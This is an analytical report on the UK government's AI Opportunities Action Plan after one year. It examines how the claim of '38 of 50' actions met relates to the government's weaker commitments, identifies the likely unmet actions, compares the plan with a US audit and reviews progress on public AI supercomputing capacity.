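# The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan after one year: what "38 of 50" counts and what was delivered

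## The 50 recommendations and the government's reply

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations on how Britain should build, attract and use artificial intelligence. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it at the request of the Labour government elected in July 2024, which published it with its reply on 13 January 2025. On 29 January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on the plan, issued a progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026). In it, DSIT said the government had "met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions", "actions" being its newer word for the recommendations. The government also published a dashboard that day, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: dashboard* (2026), showing the progress of each one.

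Influence's *January AI policy update* (2026), a roundup for public relations people, reported on 3 February that 76% of the plan was "delivered". CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) summarised the progress report for company lawyers on 6 February, and the government gave the House of Lords the figure in an answer on 10 February. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) had already graded the result "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" on 29 January itself.

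In January 2025 the government wrote its own commitment in response to each of the 50 recommendations, and in many cases it promised less than Clifford had asked for. Lewis Silkin's understanding that the government had committed itself to implementing the 50 recommendations is therefore not quite right. For the same reason, "met its commitments on 38" is a weaker claim than "delivered 76% of the plan". Judging how much weaker requires comparing the two documents of 13 January 2025.

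### Where the plan came from

Starmer and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, have each said that they commissioned the review. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) said he asked Clifford, within days of becoming prime minister, to review how Britain could seize the opportunities of AI. On the afternoon of the speech, Kyle told the House of Commons that he had asked Clifford in July 2024 (Hansard, 2025). Clifford was a safe choice because he had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, and had also worked with the previous Conservative government.

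Kyle said he and Starmer had asked Clifford to "look at our country's potential if we get everything right", rather than limit the programme to what the government machine could manage. That brief helps explain the plan's tone, and made it likely that the plan would ask for more than departments would promise on the day it was published.

Ministers presented both documents to Parliament as consecutive command papers, CP 1241 for the plan and CP 1242 for the reply. The government's website labels the plan an "independent report", although Kyle wrote its foreword. Alan Mak, the Conservative shadow technology secretary, told MPs that the plan had been ready in September 2024 and due for publication in November, and accused Labour of choosing a day when it needed to distract from the chancellor's troubles. Kyle did not respond to the point about timing. The September date seems at best partly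 right, because the footnotes to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) list web pages consulted on 15 October and 3 December 2024, so someone was still working on the text in December.

Mak also made fun of the plan's vocabulary, such as "mission delivery boards" and "local trusted intermediaries". Kyle answered that "it was not Labour's report but Matt Clifford's report", and that he had merely read the recommendations and said yes. That morning, however, Starmer had announced that Clifford would join his team in Number 10 to help develop the recommendations, so the independent reviewer would also advise the government on carrying them out.

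Clifford has since left that post. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, objected to his taking a global lobbying role with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, while remaining chair of ARIA. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Her complaint concerns ARIA and its research money, but she had welcomed the Action Plan in the Commons on the day it came out.

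### Makers and takers

Clifford gave the government three aims, each with its own section of the plan. It should invest in the foundations of AI: computing power ("compute"), data, skilled people and regulation. It should push hard for people to use AI across the economy, with the public sector piloting products early and buying them well. It should also ensure that Britain has leading AI companies of its own, so that the country becomes "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

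For the second aim, Clifford put the potential gain to the economy at £400 billion by 2030, a figure he took from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK. But most of the argument is about the third aim. Developers trained the frontier models of 2024, the most advanced of their day, with 10,000 times the computing power they had used in 2019, and Clifford expected similar growth again by 2029. If progress kept up, he argued, AI would by then be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security. Countries with frontier companies at home would share in the profits, and only they would have a say in how the systems behave, what values they reflect and how safe they are.

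Clifford argued that if AI progress slowed, Britain would still gain from using existing systems and from better infrastructure and better-trained people. If progress continued, he thought a country that had underprepared would lose much more than one that had overspent.

This argument is good for the first two aims but weaker for the third, because data centres and trained staff keep some value in a slowdown, while a public stake in a would-be national champion may not. Clifford conceded that the market alone would not pay for a new challenger to the leading companies, especially in the next two or three years. He proposed an activist state modelled on Japan's trade and industry ministry, MITI, or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. He said he was confident the country could repeat what those bodies did, but he offered little evidence that British officials were capable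 of it.

He said Britain would own only a small fraction of the compute it needed and would get the rest from private data centres at home and partnerships abroad. Starmer put the argument more simply at the launch, saying that some countries will make breakthroughs and export them, others will buy them, and Britain has to choose which to be. He also used the argument to distinguish his approach from that of the Conservatives, who in his view had been right to set up a national institute for testing AI models but wrong to leave everything else to the market.

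The recommendations fall into eight groups. Each has a number, from R1 to R50.

| Aim | Group | Recommendations | Number in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Infrastructure | R1 to R6 | 6 |
| Foundations | Data | R7 to R13 | 7 |
| Foundations | Talent | R14 to R22 | 9 |
| Foundations | Regulation and safety | R23 to R30 | 8 |
| Adoption | Government's own use of AI | R31 to R42 | 12 |
| Adoption | Public and private sectors together | R43 to R46 | 4 |
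| Adoption | Business use of AI | R47 to R49 | 3 |
| Homegrown AI | A unit for frontier AI | R50 | 1 |

Thirty of the 50 recommendations belong to the foundations and 19 to adoption. The third aim, which has the boldest argument behind it, has only one, R50. In a count out of 50, R50 carries the same weight as R46, in which Clifford asked officials to find quick wins within three months.

### How the government replied

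DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) has a foreword by Starmer, a few pages on the main policies, and then a long set of tables with a row for every recommendation. Each row has Clifford's proposal, the government's response and a delivery timeline.

The government's response begins with "Agree" for 47 of the 50 recommendations and "Partially agree" for two. Those two are R13, on a collection of British media that AI developers could license, and R21, on using the visa system to attract graduates of leading AI universities. For R24, on copyright and AI training, the government neither agreed nor disagreed. It wrote that it had launched a consultation and gave the delivery date as the end of 2024, which had already passed.

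Ministers went further in their spoken statements than in the written reply. Starmer promised that morning to take forward all the recommendations, and Kyle told MPs that he was "accepting all 50", although his own department's table shows 47 accepted. Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, asked Kyle whether accepting R24 made the consultation on the same subject pointless. He replied that the government was open-minded and listening, which is hard to reconcile with having accepted the recommendation.

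"Agree" also covers a wide range of promises. Clifford called for a faster, staged process for buying AI (R38), and the government agreed and undertook to "scope and understand options". He also urged it to procure smartly from the AI ecosystem (R43), and the full response was "Agree. DSIT will procure smartly from the AI ecosystem." He wanted the government to commit to funding regulators to build up their AI expertise (R25), and it agreed that departments would talk to their regulators about what they might need. For six of the seven data recommendations (R7 to R12), the government gave the same reply, that DSIT would explore how to take the recommendation forward.

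The commitments in other rows are firmer. The government named a place for the first AI Growth Zone, an area with extra help on power and planning for data centres (R4), and set a season for publishing a compute strategy (R1). On R23, which concerns the institute that tests AI models, Clifford had asked for continued support and for clarity on regulation. The government went further, saying that it would consult on legislation and intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. Meeting a commitment can therefore mean a good deal or almost nothing, depending on the row.

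The rows also overlap, so one piece of work could count towards two or three recommendations. The quick wins that the government listed under R46 include a pilot of an online "AI Knowledge Hub", which is also its response to R45, and the appointment of an AI lead for each of its five missions, which is R31. Its response to R44 consists partly of the procurement work it had promised under R38 and R40.

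The delivery timelines need the same care. In 20 of the 50 rows, the date is the date for an update or for further details, with no date for finishing the work. Eight of the timelines run past January 2026:

- R20 and R29 to spring 2026
- R16, R17, R18 and R22 to autumn 2026
- R15 to autumn 2027
- R2, the expansion of public supercomputing, to the financial year 2030/31

On its own timetable, then, the government never expected to have finished all 50 by the first anniversary. At most 42 had fallen due.

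The government's reply has no column for cost. Mak complained that the plan came with aspirational dates and no new money, and the reply supports his point about money. DSIT wrote that it would keep developing its policy response ahead of the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. Kyle created an AI Opportunities Unit inside DSIT to track delivery and report to him. DSIT therefore led the plan, owned most of the commitments and tracked progress on them, and it published the results a year later.

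### Who has been responsible

The people in charge have changed almost completely since the launch, and the department no longer exists.

| Office | January 2025 | January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Keir Starmer | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
| Chancellor | Rachel Reeves | Rachel Reeves | John Healey |
| Technology secretary | Peter Kyle | Liz Kendall | Post abolished |

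Kendall signed the foreword to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* because Kyle had moved to the business department in September 2025. On 20 July 2026, Young (2026) reported in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* that she had left in Burnham's first reshuffle. Later that day, Jones (2026) reported in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* that Jonathan Reynolds was back as business secretary, with science added to the job. Burnham also sacked Reeves and gave the Treasury to Healey. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, says Burnham took office on 21 July, which can't be right if he was dismissing ministers on the 20th.

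Burnham split DSIT among three departments. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (the renamed testing body). Reynolds's ministry became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Lisa Nandy's culture department regained responsibility for "digital", including the Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online public services.

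Working out the details took longer. Reynolds, Nandy and Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, set out the division of responsibilities in a letter of 8 September. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department. Reynolds is responsible for AI growth, investment and infrastructure, including the supercomputers and the growth zones. Nandy is responsible for digital skills and digital government. The Cabinet Office oversees the spread of AI through the civil service, so the recommendations on government's own use of AI, nearly all of which DSIT once held, are now split between two departments.

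Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister in DSIT, comes closest to being a single owner. He signed a letter to a Commons committee as Minister of State (Minister for Artificial Intelligence) (Narayan, 2026). He serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and is the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. He leads a new AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance, the former science minister, chairs. The taskforce's job is to direct and implement the government's AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Burnham was still prime minister on 30 November, when he wrote to the Commons Liaison Committee about AI, and Reynolds was still in his post on 7 December, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026).

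## How the government arrived at 38 of 50

Clifford made 50 recommendations, and the government answered each with a commitment that was often smaller than he had recommended. A year later, the government gave each action a status on its dashboard and marked 38 of the 50 as met. Number 10's data science team built the dashboard, according to *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* in The Stack, a technology trade publication. DSIT named no outside body that had checked the results.

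DSIT's progress report did not define "met". An action could count as met because the government had kept its promise, because it had done what Clifford recommended, or because the change Clifford wanted had happened. The first two are nearly the same for a recommendation to publish guidance, but changing how the state buys software may take years of work after the government has kept its promise.

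### How ministers worded the figure

Ministers have described the result in at least six ways. Kendall gave the first version in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (2026) on 28 January, the day before the dashboard came out. DSIT published two more on 29 January, one in the introduction to its progress report and one in Kendall's foreword. Narayan, then the department's junior minister for AI, gave a fourth the same day in a written statement, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (UK Parliament, 2026).

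The fifth came from Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government whip answering for DSIT in the Lords, in reply to a question about public sector data (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). By 20 May Narayan had given the Commons a new version, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces.

| Date in 2026 | Who and where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Kendall, speech | "delivering three quarters of the actions we promised" |
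| 29 January | DSIT, introduction to the progress report | "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions" |
| 29 January | Kendall, foreword to the same report | "met 38 of the 50 actions – three-quarters of the Plan" |
| 29 January | Narayan, written statement | "met 38 of the Action Plan's 50 commitments" |
| 10 February | Lloyd, written answer | "38 of its 50 commitments delivered against in 12 months" |
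| 20 May | Narayan, Commons | "75% of it has been delivered" |

The wording in DSIT's introduction fits the evidence best, because it makes clear that the 38 are the government's own commitments. Kendall's speech comes close, since "the actions we promised" can mean the same thing. Her foreword doesn't mention commitments, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the government had done 38 of the things Clifford proposed. Narayan's January statement attributes the commitments to the Action Plan, which contains only recommendations. By May he was claiming that three quarters of the plan itself had been delivered, and nothing the government has published supports that.

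In his foreword to the progress report, Starmer listed programmes, such as the growth zones and the NHS's use of AI to read chest X-rays, rather than citing the "38 of 50" figure. That was arguably the better way to make the case, since readers can check, for example, whether a supercomputer is running.

### Three recommendations and the replies to them

The government's commitments differ most from the recommendations in the group on its own use of AI (R31 to R42). Three rows in that group show what the government could count as "met".

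In R36, on hiring, Clifford recommended a career stream for technical specialists in the senior civil service, a technical screening process for AI recruits, and pay for AI jobs of at least 75% of the private-sector rate. The table in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) shortens the recommendation to "Specific support to hire external AI talent" and omits all three measures. DSIT replied that it would build on the hiring work of the Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a government team that makes AI tools. It gave no pay rate, number of hires or completion date, and the only date it gave was autumn 2025, for an update.

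The department could hardly have failed to keep that promise. DSIT mentions none of Clifford's three measures in its progress report, so it is unclear whether the department did what he asked. It does describe a new sourcing team, staffed partly by recruiters from Google DeepMind and X, which has helped bring the AI Security Institute to more than 100 technical staff. That fits better under R20, on headhunting, but it shows that at least one part of government can hire AI specialists.

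R38 is about procurement. Clifford asked for a staged process that would give teams small sums for pilots quickly and add heavier controls only as spending grew. He also wanted the government to pay start-ups for each round of a competition they got through, but DSIT left this out when it copied the recommendation into its table. DSIT promised to "scope and understand options". By January 2026 it had gone further, developing what it calls AI Accelerator Tenders, meant to produce tools at regional scale within six months, and giving companies a single point of contact in i.AI. DSIT therefore kept its promise and carried out part of the recommendation. The progress report gives no figures on how long a purchase now takes or how many start-ups have benefited, so the result is unknown.

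R41 is the most ambitious of the three. Clifford wanted the government to build or buy a shared base of software and AI models that could handle "tens or hundreds of millions of citizen interactions". DSIT said it would learn from other countries, such as Singapore, with its government technology agency GovTech, and explore options for building on what it already had. DSIT could meet that commitment by holding a few meetings and writing a memo, and nobody outside the department could show that it had not been met.

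DSIT describes no system of this kind in its progress report. One of the tools it does describe, the meeting note-taker Minute, supports 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. In an infographic published the same day, DSIT said that 25,000 letters to government go through a scanner daily to help identify vulnerable people sooner. That would be about nine million letters a year, but the scanner is a single tool with one task.

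| Recommendation | Promise kept? | Recommendation carried out? | Result achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R36, hiring | Almost certainly | No sign of it in the progress report | In one institute at least |
| R38, procurement | Yes | In part | No figures |
| R41, shared AI system | Probably, though outsiders can't check | No sign of it in the progress report | No |

The government could count all three of these recommendations towards the 38 if it scored them against what it promised. If it scored them against what Clifford asked for, R38 might earn half a mark, and the other two would earn nothing on the evidence in the progress report.

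The three are not unusual. In 14 of the 50 replies, the government mainly promised to explore, scope or consider something (R7 to R13, R20, R33, R38 to R41 and R44). At least six of those 14 are among the 38, because Lloyd told the Lords that the government had delivered six of the seven data recommendations (R7 to R13).

On R9, though, the government delivered more than it promised. Clifford had asked it to publish guidelines for releasing public datasets in a form that AI developers can use. The government promised only to explore the idea and publish further details, but it then published the guidelines, so R9 would count as met whether the test was the promise or the recommendation. The total of 38 matters less than how many of those recommendations are like R9 and how many are like R41.

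### Where the 12 unmet actions are

DSIT reported the status of each action only on the dashboard. It did not list the 12 unmet actions in the progress report or the infographic, and ministers have not named them in their statements to Parliament. About five of the 12 can be identified from accounts by people who described the dashboard at the time.

Lloyd said six of the seven data recommendations had been met, but she named only R7 and R9 among them, and nothing published with the dashboard identifies the unmet one. R10, which would give researchers computing time and valuable data together, is a reasonable guess because DSIT wrote that it had "paired data and compute" at Bristol and Edinburgh but then described both links in the future tense. R13, the licensable collection of British media, is another candidate because the scheme that addresses it was still a pilot.

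About four more are in the regulation and safety group, which has eight recommendations (R23 to R30). Lewis Silkin reported that the government had met only half of the regulation recommendations. The figure of four would change if Lewis Silkin was counting a narrower set than the plan's own group. *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026), a summary from the regulatory news service MLex, also reports that the government had met only some of them but gives no number.

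R24, on copyright and AI training, is certainly one of the four. R27 is probably another, because Lewis Silkin gave regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials in which firms can test products under adapted rules) as its example of unfinished work. The other two are harder to identify. Under R28, regulators should report every year on how they have helped AI innovation. DSIT wrote in January that they would begin to do so, which suggests they had not.

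That leaves seven unmet actions among the other 35, which cover computing infrastructure, skills, the use of AI in government and business, and the unit for homegrown AI.

### Unmet and late

Some of the 12 unmet commitments were not yet due. An accurate tracker should show the eight commitments due after January 2026 as unfinished, unless the work was completed early.

The number of late actions depends on whether DSIT had already marked any of the eight actions not yet due as met. If it had marked none of them, four of the 12 unmet actions were late and the other eight still had time. The government would then have met 38 of the 42 actions that had fallen due, or 90%, compared with 76% of all 50. For each of the eight that DSIT had marked as met, one more of the 12 unmet actions was late.

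Of the eight commitments not yet due, one (R29, on tools for checking AI systems) is in the regulation group, and the other seven are in infrastructure and skills. There are also seven unmet actions left to place. If these are the same seven, the government missed no deadlines outside data and regulation.

The 38 probably include at least one commitment that was met before it was due. The government had promised to "consider" how to set up a headhunting team by spring 2026 (R20), and by January the team existed. It had aimed to establish a prestigious AI scholarship by autumn 2026 (R18), and by January it had launched one, named after the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones. If the dashboard counted both as met, six of the 12 unmet commitments were late and the government had met 36 of the 42 that were due, or 86%.

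Some evidence also points to unfinished work in the parts of the plan about adoption, where every date had passed. techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), a response from the trade association for technology companies, lists areas that were "continuing to progress". They include taking AI pilots national, building AI into everyday public services and helping small businesses adopt it. The list is loose and has no recommendation numbers, so it doesn't show whether any particular action was met. But if even one of those areas accounts for an unmet action, then at least one unmet action was past its date.

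The best estimate therefore seems to be somewhat more than four late actions. The upper limit is twelve, which would require DSIT to have marked all eight of the later commitments as met early, including the expansion of public supercomputing (R2), which runs to 2030/31. That is unlikely but possible, because the government wrote that it would set out how to deliver the expansion and make a start, and DSIT could say it had done both if it scored itself only on those promises.

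### The copyright row

Recommendation 24 is the best evidence of the standard officials used because, unusually, it asked for a large change and the government's reply offered almost nothing. Clifford wanted the rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works that AI training depends on, reformed to be at least as competitive as the EU's. The reply only pointed to the consultation the government had already launched.

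If "met" means that the government did what it said in its reply, R24 was met before the Action Plan came out. Yet CMS reported from the dashboard that work on the reform was "yet to begin", and Lewis Silkin also wrote that there had been no work on it. That status looks harsh even when judged against the recommendation itself, since consultation is a normal part of changing the law and "in progress" would have been a fair description.

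The government had promised nothing further on R24, so officials had no current commitment to score and may have judged progress against the original recommendation instead. Marking copyright reform as met when no reform had happened would also have been very hard to defend in public. Either way, R24 counts against the suspicion that officials claimed every mark they could, because they had a technical argument for claiming this one and did not use it.

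The data group suggests the same. R7 to R12 share a single reply, a promise to explore, but Lloyd defended the marks for R7 and R9 by citing the guidelines and details of "kickstarter" projects that make particular datasets available, not by saying that DSIT had explored anything. If the one unmet data action is among R7 to R12, officials must have looked beyond the shared reply to tell it apart from the others.

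The government does not seem to have applied one standard throughout. In some rows officials looked at what had been achieved, and in R24 they ignored the reply altogether. In others, such as R36 and R41, if those two are among the 38, they seem to have counted only the promise. The introduction to the progress report still has the most accurate of the six wordings, but "met our commitments" is looser than it sounds.

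If the government had judged each recommendation strictly by what it had promised, R24 would have counted and the total would have been at least 39. The total would have been lower than 38 if the government had applied the standard it used for R24 to every recommendation, and R41 would have been among the first removed. How much lower depends on what the government did under each recommendation, which can't be worked out from the total alone.

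Rows with several promises are a further problem because the dashboard gives each action a single status. In R23, the government had promised to confirm the AI Security Institute's funding, consult on legislation and give the institute a statutory basis. DSIT reported £240 million for the institute in January 2026, but the progress report did not mention a consultation or a statute, so neither "met" nor "unmet" describes the action accurately. Lewis Silkin wrote that stronger AI legislation was not among the previous year's commitments. The government had not promised to legislate, but it had promised to consult on legislation.

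### Reactions and the case for a tracker

Most commentators in the first fortnight accepted the total and argued about its significance. Lewis Silkin gave a grade of "solid C", which unfairly counts all 12 unmet actions as failures, even though some were not yet due. The firm was more positive about the use of AI in the NHS, where a third of chest X-rays now go through an AI tool, and called that one of the plan's "amazing achievements".

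techUK's response is the most useful. It was careful with the number, writing that the dashboard showed 38 commitments "marked as met", and it welcomed the progress on growth zones, skills programmes and new institutions. But it thought many of the actions closest to practical effect were among those still under way. It also pointed to research on AI adoption that the government had published in the same week, which found businesses cautious and uneven in their use of AI and mostly sticking to narrow, off-the-shelf tools. Future success, techUK argued, would depend on whether organisations use AI at scale, and less on how many actions the government completes "on paper". Its members sell technology, so they have an obvious interest in more organisations buying it. The argument is right all the same.

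In the Commons in May, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson accused the government of having no coherent strategy and asked what had become of its AI bill. Narayan replied, in the exchange on Westminster Brief, that there was a very clear strategy and that the dashboard lets anyone in Britain see how the work is going. He then gave the figure of 75% and did not mention the bill.

It was a poor answer to the question about the bill, but the dashboard deserves some credit. Without it, the government could have published a list of achievements that left out the copyright dispute. Because the dashboard had an entry for every action, a law firm could tell its clients within eight days that the government had not started on R24. Governments often publish plans like this one and never review them item by item. However, the dashboard lacked a published test for "met" and somebody outside the government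 to apply it.

### An outside audit of the American plan

In the United States, by comparison, an outside body assessed the government's progress. The White House published America's AI Action Plan, with 103 recommendations, in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, reviewed the administration's progress up to 27 August 2026, using only evidence that the public can verify.

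The auditors found that the administration had completed a public output for seven of the 103 recommendations, partially implemented 54, and had work in progress on nine. They could not verify anything from public sources for the remaining 33, but acknowledged that some of that work may be happening without being made public.

Seven out of 103 is 7%, against 76% for Britain, but these percentages are very little help in judging which government did more. The British total measures the government's performance against its own replies, many of which committed it to little. The American administration wrote its plan itself, so the auditors had no separate, less demanding promises to judge it against. They also had a category for partial work, and they put most of the recommendations there. Counting every recommendation with some verified progress gives 70 of the 103, or 68%, not far from the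 British figure. The Wilson Center itself called the administration's progress "significant".

The National Science Foundation's shared AI research service has supported more than 600 research teams, with computing power and other resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. The plan had also called for a financial market in computing power, and the auditors did not treat the wider goal as complete because they found no federal market of that kind. On procurement, they credited the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, with new ways for agencies to purchase AI. But they said there was still little evidence that these had improved what agencies buy. They cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, that four agencies, including the GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

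By that method, R9 would probably count as complete, since the guidelines are public. R38 would count as partial. R41 would most likely be among the 33 that nobody outside government can verify, because there is no public record of exploring options unless a department publishes one.

The Wilson Center found the American record strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where the recommendation depended on construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. techUK observed something similar about Britain. A count of actions tends to look good early in a plan because strategies, appointments and calls for evidence come before buildings and working services.

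Britain was ahead on openness. The Wilson Center suggested that Congress require a regular public report on each of the 103 recommendations. The British government had already published something similar for its 50, though no law required it.

### Whether the dashboard has changed

There is no public sign of a new total since January 2026. At the end of February, DSIT's GOV.UK page linking to the dashboard still showed only its original publication date, 29 January. That is weak evidence, because the dashboard is on a separate website and officials could update it without changing the GOV.UK page. Narayan's figure of 75% in May is slightly better evidence. He was either rounding down January's 76% or quoting it from memory, and a minister with a higher figure would surely have used it.

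After Burnham abolished DSIT, the Cabinet Office announced the new AI Taskforce on 24 July without mentioning the 50 actions or the dashboard. It isn't clear who, if anyone, is now responsible for updating the statuses.

The total should have risen by now, because six of the eight later commitments were due during 2026, two in the spring and four in the autumn. On the government's original timetable, 48 of the 50 were due by December 2026, and only the university places (R15) and the supercomputing expansion (R2) were due later.

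## Public supercomputers

The Action Plan's commitments on supercomputers are easier to check than most of its others, because they can be judged by whether a machine is open to users. The plan's public machines belong to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives researchers and small firms free computing time. When Clifford reported, AIRR consisted of Dawn, at Cambridge, and Isambard-AI, at Bristol, and Isambard-AI had not yet fully opened.

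Four of Clifford's recommendations concern public computing. He wanted a long-term infrastructure plan with a ten-year investment commitment (R1) and an AIRR at least 20 times larger by 2030 (R2). He also wanted programme directors with the power to award large amounts of computing time (R3), and agreements with friendly countries that would give British researchers access to more kinds of machine (R6). DSIT promised to cover all four in a compute strategy, due in spring 2025. For R2, it also promised a new facility that would at least double the AIRR's capacity. DSIT could therefore meet its commitments on the other three just by publishing the strategy.

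### Why the public share can be small

In the plan DSIT published, Clifford called computing power that the state owns or allocates "sovereign" compute. He expected it to be a smaller source than private data centres or partnerships abroad because it has only a few purposes: letting the government direct computing power to national priorities, letting academics and start-ups train models, and keeping critical services running if the market fails them.

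The argument works well for emergencies, where the need is limited, but less well for research, because experiments on small models may reveal little about the much larger ones that companies sell. Clifford wanted an AIRR that could train several models a year. Who gets computing time also matters more when the public share is small, and he warned that spreading compute thinly would have little impact.

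### A long-term plan with money to 2030

DSIT published its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) on 17 July 2025, a few weeks after spring and four days after Clifford's six-month deadline. The delay was minor, but the Roadmap lacks the ten-year investment he asked for. DSIT committed up to £2 billion between then and 2030. For later years, it said only that the government would "renew commitments in the next Spending Review" and refresh the Roadmap in 2030.

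In its reply to R1, DSIT offered "a 10-year roadmap for compute", but it never promised ten years of funding. Even "10-year" is generous, because the Roadmap has a detailed plan for five years and only a page of intentions for the rest. Yet DSIT made a good case in the Roadmap for longer funding. Most of the country's public research computers were due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months, and DSIT blamed a funding system that produced such "cliff-edges".

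In his foreword to the January 2026 progress report, Starmer wrote that the government had committed £2 billion to expand compute capacity twentyfold (DSIT). The twentyfold target refers to the AIRR's capacity, but only a little over half of the money is for the AIRR. Up to £750 million is for a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

### Twenty times what?

The target is in exaFLOPs. One exaFLOP is a quintillion (1 followed by 18 zeros) calculations a second. DSIT says a billion people with calculators, each doing one sum a second, would need 665 years to match what 21 exaFLOPs can do in a second. The AIRR's ratings are in "AI exaFLOPs", which count the quick, low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, so they look much higher than the ratings of conventional scientific machines.

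By DSIT's figures, public AI capacity rose from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025, and the target for 2030 is 420. Clifford didn't specify a baseline for the twentyfold increase in R2. DSIT could have used the 2024 figure, which would have set a target of only 40 exaFLOPs and put the government halfway there within months. It deserves credit for using the 2025 figure instead, which made the target about ten times as large.

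But DSIT then cited Isambard-AI's launch in July 2025 as evidence that it was "already making good" on the twentyfold commitment. Isambard-AI supplies nearly all of the 21 exaFLOPs in the baseline, so its launch can't count as progress from there to 420. The project was already under way before the Action Plan, since DSIT's reply of January 2025 promised researchers access to the machine early that year.

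Twentyfold growth over five years is about 1.8 times a year. Clifford said the country had to "run to stand still", and in a footnote to R2 he assumed that computing needs would grow fourfold a year, or about 1,000-fold over five years. At that rate, the share of need that the AIRR meets in 2030 would be about a fiftieth of its 2025 share. The 10,000-fold growth he expected for frontier models is 500 times the AIRR's growth.

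### The Cambridge expansion

The first real addition to the baseline is at Cambridge. In January 2026 the UK government announced £36 million to increase capacity there sixfold by spring (*Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*).

The new machine, Zenith, was two or three months late, which is a short delay for a supercomputer. The University of Cambridge held the official launch in June, where a scientist from the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, described using Zenith to improve forecasts of Arctic sea ice. Some researchers therefore had it by about the end of spring. But the university's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* dates the start of its "Early Access service" to August.

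Zenith also helps with a less prominent part of R2, Clifford's request for a range of hardware suppliers so that the state wouldn't depend on one. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, Dawn on Intel's and Zenith on AMD's. Switching to Zenith should not be too difficult for users. According to the guide, code written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, the most common AI programming toolkit, generally runs on Zenith unchanged.

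An unsigned online map, *UK public-sector AI compute*, lists Dawn at 1 exaFLOP. If that is right, a sixfold increase in Dawn's capacity brings the AIRR to about 27 exaFLOPs. Steady growth towards the 2030 target of 420 exaFLOPs would have brought it to 38 by now. To reach the target from 27, capacity would have to double every year.

Falling prices make the planned expansion more feasible. Clifford assumed that by 2030 a pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computing power. The first stage of the AIRR cost £250 million, or about £12 million per exaFLOP. At that price, the remaining expansion from the 2025 baseline would cost nearly £5 billion. At an eighth of that price, it would cost about £600 million, well within the roughly £1 billion that DSIT has set aside.

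£1 billion will be enough only if prices fall before DSIT buys. If Clifford's trend holds, the average purchase could come no earlier than late 2028, or later still if the money must also cover electricity and staff. DSIT expects annual spending to rise to over £300 million in 2029, so a slow start is consistent with the target. But it leaves the government very little time to recover if a project late in the programme is delayed.

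### A missing site and a cloud service

DSIT seems to have missed one early commitment. In January 2025 it said it would choose a site and suppliers that year for the facility that was to double the AIRR. In July 2026 it was inviting expressions of interest from possible hosts for another AIRR machine, which would mix different types of chip (DSIT (2026)). If this is the promised facility, it had no site seven months after the deadline. If not, DSIT's description of the AIRR, which listed Isambard-AI, Dawn, Zenith and a future cloud service, did not include the promised facility.

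DSIT has earmarked up to £250 million for that cloud service, which would rent computing power from commercial providers. Rented capacity counts towards the twentyfold target, according to DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*, a notice seeking one company to manage the service. Renting is quicker than building, and it suits small firms that need a lot of computing power for a short time. But the government loses the capacity when the contract ends, so it could reach 420 exaFLOPs in 2030 and have much less in 2031.

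In a small trial, the UK government's *Cloud access call* let small and medium-sized firms apply for up to £400,000 of cloud computing per project. Applications opened on 17 July 2026 and closed a week later, which must have favoured firms that had a proposal ready.

### Edinburgh

The Edinburgh machine is mainly for scientific modelling, such as weather, aircraft and drug research, though it will also run AI work. Clifford left this kind of computing out of his review, except to urge the government to settle its plans soon. Salmon (2026) recalled in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* that Labour and the Conservatives had long argued over whether the previous government ever funded the project. The Spending Review of June 2025 provided up to £750 million, and the machine was due to come online in early 2027, according to DSIT's Roadmap.

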